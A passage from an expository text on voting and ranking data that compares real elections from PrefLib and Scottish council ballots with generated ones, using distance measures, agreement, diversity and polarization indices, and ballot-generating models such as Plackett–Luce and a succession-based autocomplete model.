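The city rankings are at an average distance of 29 from antagonism and 43 from stratification. Boehmer and Schaar describe them as the first known real dataset that is clearly closer to antagonism, and suggest that some indicators rank cities in conflicting ways. For example, large cities tend to offer more kinds of healthcare but also to have more pollution, so a city near the top of one ranking may be near the bottom of the other.

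The two distances are weaker evidence for this conflict than they appear. With 15 candidates, uniformity is about 37 from antagonism and 56 from stratification, so an election near uniformity can be closer to antagonism than to stratification even if its voters don't form opposing camps. The city rankings are closer than uniformity to both reference points, but chance may explain part of that because there were only 12 original votes.

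The swap distances are a more direct test. Their average of 49.2 includes repeated votes, because two draws pick the same indicator one time in twelve. Two different indicators disagree on an average of about 53.6 of the 105 pairs. This is slightly more than the 52.5 expected from unrelated rankings, but less than the 57.3 expected if the indicators formed two exactly opposed camps of six.

Faliszewski and colleagues also found some opposition in the original 12 rankings of all 216 cities. On their polarization index, which is 0 for identity and 1 for antagonism, the city rankings score 0.40.

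Whether two indicator rankings conflict depends on which end of each scale the researcher treats as good. If the most polluted city were listed first, the healthcare and pollution rankings would agree. Researchers do not make this choice for human voters, who decide for themselves what to rank first.

### Agreement at the top, middle and bottom

All the other datasets are closer to stratification than to antagonism. To see why, Boehmer and Schaar divided each ranking into three overlapping parts of eight places and counted how many candidates two votes shared in each part.

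| Part | Positions | Shared by two votes, on average | Shared by all votes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1–8 | 6.06 | 2.63 |
| Middle | 5–12 | 5.27 | 1.63 |
| Bottom | 8–15 | 6.10 | 2.65 |

Two random rankings would share 4.27 candidates in each part of the ranking, whether top, middle or bottom. The votes agree more than that in all three parts, but least in the middle. Weekly football has one of the largest gaps between the middle and the two ends. On average, all votes have 4.2 teams in common at the top and 4.2 at the bottom, but only 1.8 in the middle. Boehmer and Schaar find this natural, since a season usually has some clearly strong teams and some clearly weak ones, while the order of the rest is more a matter of opinion.

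Antagonism has the opposite pattern because one camp reverses the other's ranking, which swaps the top and bottom candidates but leaves the middle ones in the middle. In an antagonism election of this size, two votes would share an average of about 4.4 candidates at the top and 7.5 in the middle. The real rankings are much closer to stratification, in which all voters agree on who belongs in the upper and lower halves. The city rankings are the only dataset in which the top and bottom do not show more agreement than the middle, which fits their unusual position.

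A candidate can leave the top part of a ranking only by moving down, but can leave the middle part in either direction. A Mallows model, in which every neighbouring pair is equally easy to confuse, would therefore also show less agreement in the middle, so the pattern does not prove that judges find average candidates harder to assess. The pattern explains why these elections are far from antagonism, whatever causes the disagreement.

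In the datasets near identity, enough candidates appear in the same part of every vote that their order can also be compared. The votes agree more on the order at the top than at the bottom, especially in boxing and tennis. Boehmer and Schaar say this is because moving up a place is harder among the best competitors.

### Whether these are elections

Tour stages and pollution indices do not express anyone's preferences, which is an obvious objection to treating them as votes. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, the published version of their paper, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) replaced "Elections" in the title with "Ranking Data" but defended the approach more firmly than in the first version. They argue that politics is no longer the main application of voting methods, because people also use them to combine rankings in recommender systems, in groups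 of interacting software agents and in sport. This reasoning also covers time-based votes, since competitions often combine results from different days to choose an overall winner.

Treating rankings as votes works well for some of the datasets. Formula 1 awards points for finishing places and adds them up over a season, which amounts to a voting rule with races as voters. University rankings combine separate criteria in a similar way. The approach works less well for tennis, because each weekly ranking already combines about a year of results, and there is little reason to merge fifty of them into another ranking.

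The data therefore suit experiments on methods for combining rankings, such as measuring how long an algorithm takes or how often two rules choose different winners. They are much less useful for learning how people vote. An experimenter could calculate whether changing the order of finishers in one Tour stage would change the winner, but that would not show how often real voters have a reason to misreport their preferences.

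PrefLib gives all 16 of the project's datasets the tag "Election", which it also gives the Irish and Glasgow ballots, so filtering by that tag alone returns tennis rankings and council ballots in the same list. On a separate page, *Data Collected by Niclas Boehmer and Nathan Schaar*, PrefLib advises users to read the paper carefully to understand where the rankings came from.

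## Unprocessed PrefLib ballots compared by agreement, diversity and polarization

Faliszewski and colleagues compared elections from PrefLib without processing the ballots. They started with the datasets under PrefLib's broad "Election" tag whose files contain strict rankings, complete or incomplete. If a dataset had more than ten files, they drew ten at random. They left out some of Boehmer and Schaar's rankings that evolve over time. The roughly 160 elections they collected have from 3 to about 2,600 candidates and from 4 to about 64,000 voters. They needed a new distance to compare elections of such different sizes.

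### Why the older distances cannot cover all sizes

Faliszewski and colleagues prove that no distance can meet two desirable requirements at once. It would have to agree with the isomorphic swap distance whenever two elections have the same size. It would also have to put any two identity elections at distance zero, however many candidates they have, and do the same for antagonism and uniformity.

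The swap distance between antagonism and uniformity is 4/9 of the largest possible distance with three candidates and 11/18 with four. For three candidates, uniformity can be represented by six voters who each cast a different ranking of A, B and C. Three of them are 0, 1 and 1 swaps from the ranking A, B, C, and the other three are 0, 1 and 1 swaps from its reverse. The total is 4 swaps, and the maximum for an election of this size is 9.

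If a distance treated the three-candidate and four-candidate antagonism elections as identical, and likewise the two uniformity elections, then antagonism and uniformity would be equally far apart at both sizes. This follows from the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two elections is never greater than the total distance through other elections. With three candidates, antagonism and uniformity are 4/9 apart, but with four candidates their swap distance is 11/18.

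The positionwise distance has the same problem. Uniformity is always at the maximum distance from identity, but its distance from antagonism is 0.40 of that maximum with four candidates and 0.49 with twelve.

Faliszewski and colleagues tried several compromises. One adds candidates whom nobody ranks to the smaller election until the sizes match, but this bunches the smaller elections together on a map. Another deletes random candidates from the larger election and averages the resulting swap distances, which violates the triangle inequality. For example, if two voters cast each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, the election is 8/9 from three-candidate identity. Deleting any one candidate leaves a 4–2 contest, which is 2/3 from two-candidate identity. The two identity elections are at distance zero, so the route through two-candidate identity totals 2/3, less than the direct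 distance of 8/9. Such failures were common in their experiments.

They did find a usable version of the positionwise distance, which treats places as fractions of a ballot. Under this version, all uniformity elections are at distance zero from each other, however many candidates they have. Identity elections with different numbers of candidates are not, because a unanimous winner fills the top third of a ballot with three candidates but only the top sixth of a ballot with six.

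### Three indices and the DAP distance

The alternative is to describe each election by a few numbers that mean roughly the same at any size, and then compare the numbers. Agreement is the simplest. For each pair of candidates, take the difference between the number of voters who prefer one and the number who prefer the other, as a share of all *n* voters. If the split is 60 to 40, the agreement is 0.2. To allow for truncated ballots, Faliszewski and colleagues also count the voters who tie the pair and use whichever number is larger:

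agr(*a*, *b*) = max(|*N*(*a* ≻ *b*) − *N*(*b* ≻ *a*)|, *N*(*a* ∼ *b*)) / *n*.

Here *N*(*a* ≻ *b*) is the number of voters who prefer *a* to *b*, and *N*(*a* ∼ *b*) is the number who tie them. The agreement index *A* is the average over all pairs.

Low agreement can mean two opposed camps, as in an antagonism election, or a wide spread of opinions, as in a uniformity election. Both elections have an agreement of 0. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) separates the two cases by measuring how well a few rankings can represent all the voters. One ranking represents an antagonism election badly, but two represent it perfectly. In a uniformity election with many candidates, even five rankings leave most voters far from the nearest one.

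Let *K*ᵢ be the smallest total swap distance from the voters to their nearest representative when *i* of the election's own ballots serve as representatives. The other two indices are

*D* = (2/5) · (*K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₃ + *K*₄ + *K*₅) / (*n* · *m*(*m* − 1)/2),

*P* = 2 · (*K*₁ − *K*₂) / (*n* · *m*(*m* − 1)/2).

Diversity, *D*, is high when even five ballots represent the voters poorly. Polarization, *P*, is high when a second representative helps a great deal.

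The 2023 definitions allowed any rankings as representatives, but finding the best ones is NP-hard. Restricting the choice to actual ballots at most doubles the total distance. Finding the best set of ballots is still hard, so a program starts with some set and keeps swapping one ballot for another as long as this reduces the total. The original diversity index used every number of representatives up to the number of voters, with less weight on larger numbers. The newer version stops at five to save time. Faliszewski and colleagues concede that this version may look somewhat ad hoc but believe that their results do not depend on the details.

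As an example, take again the four voters whose ballots are A, B, C, D; B, A, D, C; D, C, B, A; and C, A. Their swap distances are:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Voter 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Voter 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

With voter 1 as the only representative, the total is 2 + 6 + 2.5 = 10.5, and no other voter does better. The best two representatives are voters 1 and 3. Voter 2 is then 2 from the nearest one and voter 4 is 2.5 away, so *K*₂ = 4.5. Three representatives leave a total of 2, and four leave nothing. The divisor is 4 voters times 6 pairs, or 24, which gives

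*D* = 0.4 · (10.5 + 4.5 + 2) / 24 = 0.28 and *P* = 2 · (10.5 − 4.5) / 24 = 0.50.

Only two pairs contribute to agreement. Three voters prefer A to D and one prefers D to A, which gives 1/2. Two prefer B to D, one prefers D to B and one ties them, which gives 1/4. The other four pairs are split 2–2. The average over six pairs is 0.125.

The DAP distance between two elections is the ordinary straight-line distance between their three numbers:

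DAP(*E*, *F*) = √((*D*_E − *D*_F)² + (*A*_E − *A*_F)² + (*P*_E − *P*_F)²).

The reference values for (*D*, *A*, *P*) are (0, 1, 0) for identity and (0.2, 0, 1) for antagonism. Uniformity approaches (1, 0, 0) as the number of candidates grows. The four-voter election is 0.52 from antagonism, 0.88 from the limit for uniformity and 1.05 from identity. The three reference points are between 1.28 and 1.43 apart, so this distance, unlike the positionwise distance, clearly separates a split electorate from a disorganised one.

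### How size and truncation affect the distance

Faliszewski and colleagues found that the DAP distance correlated strongly with the isomorphic swap distance on generated elections. They also generated pairs of elections from the same model, one with 16 candidates and the other with 8 to 24, and found the two closer under DAP than under the positionwise distance. When they extended the test to 100 candidates, the distance between impartial-culture elections of different sizes was a little over 10% of the largest observed distance, and the distance between Euclidean ones was a little over 6%.

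Cutting complete ballots to the top half of the candidates moved most elections by less than 5% of the largest distance, but it moved impartial-culture elections by up to 15% and antagonism elections by up to 30%. For example, if two opposed camps each rank only their top eight of 16 candidates, polarization falls from 1 to 0.77 and agreement rises from 0 to 0.23, because each camp now ties the candidates whom the other camp ranks.

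The distance is less reliable when candidates are missing from ballots at random, as drivers are when they fail to finish a race. When each candidate had a 50% chance of being left off each ballot, elections from very different models formed one dense cluster. The positions of Formula 1 seasons on the map are therefore less certain than those of elections with ordinary truncated ballots.

### The numbers for real elections

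Faliszewski and colleagues computed the values in the table. Rows that cover several elections show a range. For Dublin North, they averaged diversity and polarization over 20 samples of 500 votes.

| Election or dataset | Diversity | Agreement | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin North, 2002 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Debian leadership, 2002 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| ERS, 460 voters | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
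| ERS, 195 voters | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| New South Wales, 10 contests | 0.21–0.31 | 0.44–0.63 | 0.11–0.33 |
| APA, 10 elections | 0.41–0.54 | 0.16–0.41 | 0.16–0.30 |
| T-shirt designs | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Breakfast items, 6 elections | 0.47–0.57 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.05–0.24 |
| Formula 1, 10 seasons | 0.19–0.45 | 0.51–0.72 | 0.04–0.12 |
| Web search, 10 queries | 0.15–0.20 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.20–0.38 |
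| Spotify daily charts, 10 days | 0.08–0.09 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.02–0.03 |

The political elections vary a good deal. For example, one of the two ERS elections is almost twice as diverse as the other, though both had ten candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues found that political elections, including those from Glasgow, occupy roughly the same area of the map as surveys, and suggest that experimenters might treat the two types alike. Only sport stands out, with nearly all of its elections closer to identity than to uniformity. Figure skating comes closest to identity, which is natural because its judges watch the same performances on the same day.

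Dublin North is almost equally far from identity (0.74) and uniformity (0.73). On the earlier map of ten-candidate elections with completed ballots, all the political elections were closer to uniformity.

*Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* describes the ranked elections as having low polarization, mid to high diversity and low to mid agreement. This fits the APA and breakfast elections well, but agreement is higher than diversity in all ten New South Wales contests.

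### Polarization with few candidates or few voters

No real election lies near antagonism. Faliszewski and colleagues name some APA, Netflix and web-search elections as the ones that weakly stand out for polarization. These all have few candidates or few voters, and either condition raises the polarization index even without opposing camps.

With few candidates, two opposite rankings summarize almost any electorate fairly well, so polarization can be well above zero even when voters are not split into camps. A uniformity election, in which votes are spread evenly over all possible rankings, has a polarization of at least 0.39 with four candidates and at least 0.33 with five. For larger uniformity elections, Faliszewski and colleagues reported 0.23 with 8 candidates, 0.13 with 20 and 0.02 with 500. The APA elections have five candidates and all score below 0.33, so their scores are not evidence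 of rival camps of academics and clinicians. Such camps may still exist, because truncation tends to lower the index.

Small electorates have a similar effect. When *n* voters rank a long list in unrelated ways, any two ballots are about half the maximum distance apart. Adding a second ballot as a representative then reduces the distance only for the voter who cast it, so polarization is about 1/*n*. For four unrelated search engines it would be 0.25, well within the observed range. Four voters also cannot be very diverse by this measure, because *K*₄ and *K*₅ are always zero with so few ballots.

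The polarization of the Movehub city rankings is more clearly above the level for unrelated rankings. The twelve rankings have a polarization of 0.40 and an agreement of 0.21, while twelve unrelated rankings would have about 0.08 and 0.23. The indicators therefore disagree about as much as unrelated rankings would, but they fall into two groups much more clearly. This is stronger evidence of opposition than their average swap distance, which was barely above the value for unrelated rankings.

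### Unranked candidates as a source of agreement

When voters leave the same two candidates unranked, the agreement index counts them as agreeing about those candidates. The effect is easy to see in PrefLib datasets that contain both a short and a long version of the same contest or survey.

One Minneapolis contest from 2009 has two versions with the same 36,655 voters. The version that includes write-in names has 379 candidates, a diversity of 0.01 and an agreement of 0.99. Its closest generated counterpart is a Mallows election with a norm-φ of 0.01, which is almost perfect unanimity. The version with nine candidates has an agreement of 0.56, and its closest match has a norm-φ of 0.39. Voters' opinions of the main candidates are the same in both versions, but about 95% of the pairs among the 379 candidates consist of two names outside the nine, and hardly any voter ranked either of them.

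The length of the list has the same effect in the sushi survey. Agreement was 0.32 when people ranked all ten kinds on the short list, and 0.81 when they ranked their ten favourites out of 100. The 90 kinds each person left unranked are tied with one another and form 4,005 of the 4,950 pairs, or 81%, so ties account for the entire 0.81.

The effect of ties is even clearer in the Patras survey, where agreement is 0.69 for cities and 0.76 for countries. Visitors ranked six of 36 cities, so each left 435 of the 630 pairs (69%) tied. For six of 48 countries, the share is 76%. Too few visitors compared any given pair to outweigh the ties, so the index would have been almost the same if every visitor had guessed at random or if they had all agreed perfectly. Filling in the ballots at random made the same survey look like impartial culture, so neither method shows whether the visitors agreed.

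Ties can also make a divided electorate look united. Suppose half of the voters name only X and the other half only Y in a contest with ten candidates. Every voter ties the other eight candidates, which form 28 of the 45 pairs. The election has an agreement of 0.80, a polarization of 0.20 and a diversity of 0.04, so it is much closer to identity than to antagonism. Where voters may mark a single candidate, as in New South Wales, low polarization is therefore weak evidence that the electorate is not split.

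Whether missing candidates should be treated as tied depends on why they are missing. A voter who has never heard of a write-in candidate may well be indifferent to them, but a visitor in Patras could not rank the 30 cities missing from the form. The positionwise distance is instead based on the assumption that voters could have ranked the missing candidates but did not report that ranking, so it spreads those candidates evenly over the empty places. Faliszewski and colleagues also used this distance to map the raw elections with up to 200 candidates. On that map, many political elections, including those from Glasgow and New South Wales, lay much closer to uniformity.

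### Generated elections that come close

For comparison, Faliszewski and colleagues generated elections with 20 candidates and 1,000 voters. Most PrefLib elections fell among three groups of them:

- Mallows elections with a norm-φ between 0.2 and 0.7;
- urn elections with a contagion parameter α between 0.2 and 0.5, or up to 2 to include elections with large blocs of identical ballots;
- Euclidean elections in 2 to 10 dimensions, with points spread uniformly over a square, a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

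They recommend these models and ranges for generating realistic data. For the Mallows and urn models, they drew lines on the map around most of the real elections, leaving out those very close to identity, and took the parameter values that fell between them. They considered only an election's horizontal position, so the ranges are rough guides and not statistical estimates.

The Mallows range barely overlaps the earlier recommendation of 0.7 to 0.8, which came from completed ballots. Much of the difference probably comes from the treatment of missing ranks, since filling them in at random makes voters look less united and treating them as ties makes voters look more united. Complete ballots generated at a norm-φ of 0.36 to imitate the Patras cities will show voters agreeing on most pairs, although the survey contains no evidence of such agreement. Elections whose ballots were complete from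 the start avoid this problem. Of the six breakfast elections, five are closest to Euclidean elections and one to a Mallows election with a norm-φ of 0.51.

The map also has an area with many real elections and no generated ones. Several political elections have no close match. The nearest generated election is 0.10 away from both the Irish constituency with 14 candidates and a British Labour Party leadership election, and 0.12 away from the Minneapolis contest with nine candidates. In all of these, voters could stop ranking wherever they liked or had limited space, whereas every generated voter ranked all 20 candidates. Missing ranks, rather than unusual opinions, may therefore explain part of the gap. Cutting the generated ballots to realistic lengths would test this. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest looking for new statistical cultures that cover the area where only real elections appear.

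### The new verdict on the urn model

Faliszewski and colleagues concluded from the map of raw ballots that the urn model does generate realistic elections, although papers from 2021 and 2023, partly by the same researchers, had argued that it does not. For each of the ten New South Wales contests, Dublin North and the 2002 Debian election, the closest generated election is an urn election.

The urn model fits raw ballots better than completed ones because it produces blocs of identical rankings, and short ballots are often identical. Two voters who mark only the same favourite cast the same ballot, but after random completion their ballots will usually differ. The model also fits better when there are few candidates, because fewer different ballots are possible. Larger complete elections with human voters support the model less. The T-shirt survey, the short sushi list and the breakfast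 elections have 10 to 15 candidates, and none is closest to an urn election.

The new study also replaced the 2021 paper's positionwise distance with DAP, which may explain the different conclusion as much as the use of raw ballots does.

The α of the nearest urn election gives little information about the real election. It is 0.29 for several New South Wales contests, a cycling race, a university ranking and a web search with four voters. At this value, two voters in an urn election have a 22% chance of casting identical ballots through copying, but the sizes of the blocs depend heavily on the first few draws, so two urn elections with the same α can have very different indices.

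### Different elections with the same three numbers

Closeness under DAP is also fairly easy to achieve, because the real elections occupy a limited region where several models overlap. For example, Faliszewski and colleagues describe the country rankings as lying close to Mallows elections, yet the nearest generated election to each ranking is a Euclidean one with five or ten dimensions. The two models rest on quite different assumptions about why voters disagree.

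DAP does detect some differences that the positionwise distance misses. In an earlier example, one election had six voters who each ranked three candidates differently, and another had six voters who cast A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B twice each. The positionwise distance between these elections is zero, but their DAP distance is 0.38, mainly because agreement is 0 in the first and 1/3 in the second.

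However, reversing every complete ballot changes none of the three indices. Suppose six voters all rank A first and cast every possible order of B, C and D below. In a second election, six voters all rank A last and cast every possible order of the others above, so B, C and D are tied. The two elections have the same diversity, agreement and polarization, so their DAP distance is zero, but their positionwise distance is 80% of the maximum. A generated election can therefore match a real one on all three indices and still differ from it this much.

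## Scottish council ballots and models trained on them

Several political elections on the map of unprocessed ballots did not closely resemble any generated election, possibly because their voters left many candidates unranked. The Scottish council elections allow a much closer look at such voters. The 1,070 multi-seat contests contain about 5.5 million ballots. Nearly all of them filled three or four seats, and the median contest had 4,863 voters.

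### How many candidates voters rank

Bardal and colleagues found that about 14% of the ballots rank a single candidate and 58% rank fewer candidates than there are seats. The share of complete ballots depends on whether ballots that leave out one candidate are included, since that candidate can only be last. *New Fairness Criteria for Truncated Ballots in Multi-Winner Ranked-Choice Elections* (Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune, 2024) includes them and gives 13.2%. *An autocomplete model for elections* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026) counts only ballots that name everyone, which lowers the share to 11.6%.

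In *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, McCune and Naber (2026) found the same pattern of ballot lengths whatever the number of candidates and seats. Most ballots rank no more candidates than there are seats, a small but noticeable group ranks every candidate, and very few fall in between.

McCune and Naber suggest that some voters rank few candidates because they find long rankings difficult or don't care about the remaining candidates, while others may fear helping someone they oppose. The ballots do not show which reason applies. Electoral rules may matter too. In local elections in New South Wales, voters must rank at least half as many candidates as there are seats. McCune and Naber found that 20.9% of ballots there named no candidate still in the running in the final round, compared with 27.9% in Scotland.

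### Pentland Hills, 2017

Pentland Hills, a ward on the south-western edge of Edinburgh, elected four councillors in 2017. Seven candidates stood:

- Conservative: Graeme Bruce and Susan Webber
- Scottish National Party (SNP): Neil Gardiner and Ernesta Noreikiene
- Labour: Ricky Henderson
- Liberal Democrat: Emma Farthing
- Green: Evelyn Weston

In the 11,315 ballots described in *Metric Geometry for Ranking-Based Voting* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026), voters ranked 3.2 candidates on average. Of these voters, 967 ranked only one candidate and 1,431 ranked all seven. Seven candidates allow 8,659 different ballots, if a ballot that names six of them counts as complete, and voters cast 1,238 of these at least once.

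The votes were spread very unevenly across rankings. Eighteen rankings received at least 100 votes each and together accounted for more than half of all votes. Another 660 rankings received one vote each, making up more than half of the different rankings but less than 6% of the votes.

The most common ballot, cast by 1,342 voters (almost 12% of the total), ranked Bruce first, Webber second and nobody else. Scottish ballot papers list candidates alphabetically by surname, so these voters ranked the two Conservatives in the order printed on the paper. They may have just followed that order, or they may have preferred Bruce, and there is no way to tell from the ballots alone. The ward had four seats but only two Conservative candidates, so voters who wanted to rank only Conservatives could rank only two people. This may be one reason why so many Scottish ballots rank fewer candidates than there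 are seats.

### Party blocs across Scotland

Duchin and Tapp looked for groups of like-minded voters without using party labels. As with the polarization index, they chose the two ballots that best represented the voters, then used these as centres and grouped each voter with the nearer one. In Pentland Hills, one centre was always the ballot that ranks Bruce and then Webber. The other always began with Gardiner and Noreikiene, the two SNP candidates, again in alphabetical order. One version of the method produced groups of 6,513 and 4,802 voters.

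With three centres, the third centre ranked Farthing first and Henderson second, and the groups closely matched the party of each voter's first choice. A standard score for choosing the number of groups was best for two groups but also good for three. The method finds two groups in any electorate, so it shows which voters are alike but not how deeply they are divided.

Duchin and Tapp also grouped the candidates by the distance between them, which is the average difference in their points across ballots. With seven candidates, a first place is worth six points, a second place five, and so on, while unranked candidates get none. On the most common Pentland Hills ballot, Bruce has six points and Webber five, so they are one point apart, while Bruce and Gardiner are six apart. Gardiner and Weston are zero apart on this ballot, but only because it ranks neither of them. A second method avoids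 this by averaging over all possible ways to complete the ballot, which puts Gardiner and Weston two places apart on average.

Across Scotland, 855 contests had at least two candidates from the same major party. When Duchin and Tapp divided the candidates in each contest into two groups, the first method separated same-party candidates in only eight contests, and the second in three. A random split of seven candidates into groups of three and four would separate a given pair 57% of the time, so voters treat candidates of the same party as similar. The SNP and the Greens were the two parties most consistently close to each other, although one might have expected the SNP to be closer to Labour or the Liberal Democrats.

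Party loyalty is far from complete, however. Bardal and colleagues describe a 2012 contest in Midlothian in which 2,099 voters ranked one of the two Labour candidates first, but only 1,624 of them ranked the other second. The rest stopped after one name or ranked another party's candidate second.

### What standard models leave out

The usual statistical cultures generate complete ballots, so they produce none of the short ballots that dominate the Scottish data. They also miss much of the pattern of which candidates appear together on ballots.

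- Impartial culture would spread the Pentland Hills votes almost evenly over the 5,040 complete rankings, with about two votes for each.
- An urn model could produce one ranking with 1,342 votes, but the other popular rankings would be unrelated to it. Real supporters of a party often cast variations on the same ballot, such as Gardiner and Noreikiene with or without Weston in third place.
- A Mallows model does produce variations, but around a single central ranking, which suits the supporters of one party better than a whole ward. A mixture of several Mallows models could represent the different parties.
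- A Euclidean model can place candidates of the same party close together, but any alphabetical order within a party would be a coincidence.

Truncating the generated ballots does not solve the problem if the program sets their lengths independently of their rankings. A ballot that starts with Bruce and Webber would then be no more likely to end after two names than one that starts with Bruce and Noreikiene. In the real election, 1,342 voters stopped after Bruce and Webber, and nobody stopped after Bruce and Noreikiene.

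### Drawing candidates with an option to stop

The Plackett–Luce model gives each candidate a weight and fills a ballot by drawing candidates one at a time. The chance of drawing a candidate is that candidate's weight divided by the total weight of everyone not yet drawn. If A, B and C have weights 4, 3 and 1, the ballot A, B, C has probability 4/8 × 3/4 × 1, or 37.5%.

The model can also produce short ballots if "stop" is added as an extra option with its own weight:

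probability that *c* comes next = *w*(*c*) / (*w*(stop) + total weight of the unranked candidates).

Suppose candidates B and C have weights 3 and 1, and "stop" has weight 2. After A, the chance of stopping is 2/(3 + 1 + 2), or one in three. After A and B, it is 2/(1 + 2), or two in three. A fixed stop weight makes stopping more likely with every draw because the total weight of the remaining candidates falls. But Scottish voters who rank well past the number of seats tend to rank everyone, so the stop weight would have to change with the position on the ballot to fit this pattern.

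Awadelkarim and Ugander (2024), in *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders*, argue that the length of a ballot is informative. With three candidates, the ballots "A, B" and "A, B, C" express the same preferences, and most models treat them as the same event. Researchers who need short ballots cut generated rankings at a fixed length or copy the lengths from real data. But people who list one option may have different preferences from people who list five, and a method that chooses the length separately from the ranking cannot reflect this.

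Awadelkarim and Ugander tested six models on San Francisco data. They used five elections with three to eight candidates, and two years of kindergarten applications in which families ranked an average of nine or ten of 152 programmes. They fitted each model to four-fifths of a dataset and measured how well it predicted the remaining fifth.

A fixed stop weight gave the worst predictions. For the elections, the model that predicted best lets all the weights, including the candidates', change with position. But when Awadelkarim and Ugander used it to generate ballots for one of them, it produced full-length ballots, so predicting individual ballots well does not guarantee a realistic collection of them. A simpler model, in which only the stop weight changes, matched the real lengths at least as well as models that draw the length separately.

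A Plackett–Luce model with a stop option still cannot represent party order. Ranking Bruce removes him from the draw, but whether Webber or Gardiner is more likely to come next still depends only on their weights.

### Counting which candidate follows which

The model that Duchin and Tapp introduced in October 2026 is based on exactly this information. They call it "autocomplete" because it works like early predictive text, which suggested a next word based on the previous one. Suppose ten voters cast these ballots:

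- 3 voters: A, B
- 1 voter: A
- 1 voter: A, C
- 2 voters: B, A, C
- 2 voters: C, B
- 1 voter: C

A program first counts how often each candidate comes directly after each other candidate. Seven ballots rank A. On three of them B comes next, on three C comes next, and one ends with A. The program then divides these counts by seven. A start/stop symbol marks both ends of every ballot, so the program can count first choices and endings in the same way. The result is the succession matrix:

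| Current | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5/10 | 2/10 | 3/10 | – |
| A | – | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| B | 2/7 | – | 0 | 5/7 |
| C | 0 | 2/6 | – | 4/6 |

To generate a ballot, the program begins at "start" and moves at random according to these probabilities until it reaches "stop". Each move depends only on the current candidate, so the walk can return to someone it has already visited. For example, it might produce A, B, A, C, which is not a valid ballot. Duchin and Tapp consider several ways to repair it:

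- Reject: discard the whole ballot and begin again.
- Terminate: end the ballot at the first repeat, which gives A, B.
- Keep first: delete only the repeated name, which gives A, B, C.
- Loop erasure: delete the detour that led back to A, which gives A, C.

The program can also prevent repeats during the walk by ignoring candidates already on the ballot and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to one. After A and B, the walk cannot return to A, and no voter ranked C directly after B, so the ballot ends. Duchin and Tapp used this version in their main comparisons with other summaries.

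Preventing repeats usually shortens ballots. The ten real ballots rank 2.0 candidates on average, but the generated ones rank about 1.73. Duchin and Tapp correct this by multiplying the odds of stopping by a constant. For example, the odds of stopping after C are two to one, and halving them makes stopping and continuing equally likely. Setting the odds to zero makes the walk continue as long as it can. Here it could still get stuck after A and B, but such missing transitions are rare in real data. Of the 25,985 pairs of candidates who stood against each other in the Scottish contests, all but two appear next to each other in both orders on some ballots.

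Maximum entropy, a more computationally intensive method, works with valid ballots from the start. Among all ballot distributions with the right succession matrix, it selects the least structured. It also preserves the average ballot length, but the calculation becomes impractical even with a moderate number of candidates.

In Duchin and Tapp's succession matrix, the chance of stopping depends on the last candidate ranked but not on that candidate's position. Five of the seven real ballots that rank B in the example end with B, always in second place, but the model uses the same chance of stopping when B comes first. As a result, when the program prevents repeats, about 14% of the generated ballots name only B, although none of the ten voters did this. Awadelkarim and Ugander's stop weights can vary with position but ignore which candidates came before.

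### Tests on held-out ballots

Duchin and Tapp tested the model on the 282 Scottish contests with seven candidates, the most common field size. The succession matrix for each of these contests contains 56 numbers. For comparison, they built two generators from summaries of similar size. The positional generator uses the frequency matrix and a stop option, filling each place according to how often real voters put each candidate there. The head-to-head generator inserts candidates into a list one at a time, according to the shares of voters who prefer one candidate to another.

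In the first test, the generators used a random 20% of each contest's ballots to produce as many ballots as were in the held-out 80%. A held-out ballot counted as covered if the generated election contained the same ranking. The succession model covered about as many held-out ballots as resampling, which draws repeatedly from the 20%.

However, resampling cannot produce a ranking that is missing from the training ballots, and the held-out ballots contain many such rankings. In Pentland Hills, roughly 760 of the 1,238 rankings appear only among the held-out ballots. The succession model came closest of all the methods to the real share of new rankings. Repeating the Pentland Hills test with 20 random splits barely changed the results.

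The next table shows how many different rankings each method would produce in 9,052 Pentland Hills ballots, which is 80% of the total.

| Source of ballots | Rankings cast once | Rankings cast six or more times | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ballots | 598 | 183 | 1,098 |
| Succession | 666 | 167 | 1,180 |
| Positional | 639 | 227 | 1,165 |
| Head-to-head | 2,369 | 222 | 3,538 |
| Resampling | 21 | 243 | 470 |
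| Impartial culture, complete ballots | 1,502 | 52 | 4,204 |
| Impartial culture, all lengths | 4,675 | 1 | 6,624 |

The positional generator produces about the right number of rare rankings, but some are implausible. It would produce the ballot "Bruce, Noreikiene" about 236 times, although no voter cast it. Many voters put Bruce first and many put Noreikiene second, but they are mostly different voters, and the frequency matrix does not record which placements occur together. The head-to-head generator would produce this ballot 46 times and the succession model 12 times. The succession model's worst error in this ward was the ballot "Webber, Farthing, Weston", which it would produce about 15 times and the positional generator about 20 times.

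Duchin and Tapp designed these comparisons to show which summary retains the most information. They did not test their model against the best fitted ranking models, such as Awadelkarim and Ugander's, so it is not known which would generate more realistic Scottish ballots.

### Completing partial ballots

The second test used only ballots that ranked at most four candidates. Each generator had to predict the complete ballots from the same contest. As a benchmark, Duchin and Tapp filled in the short ballots by adding the missing candidates in random order. They measured how much the generated ballots would have to change to match the real complete ones. Only the succession model did better than the benchmark.

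The positional generator was at a disadvantage because short ballots contain no information about fifth place or below, so it had to reuse the frequencies for fourth place. The succession model can fill a later place on a long ballot using a pair of neighbouring candidates from anywhere on a short one. The test did not include the method that copies choices from voters whose ballots begin the same way. With these training ballots, that method would have had nothing to copy after fourth place.

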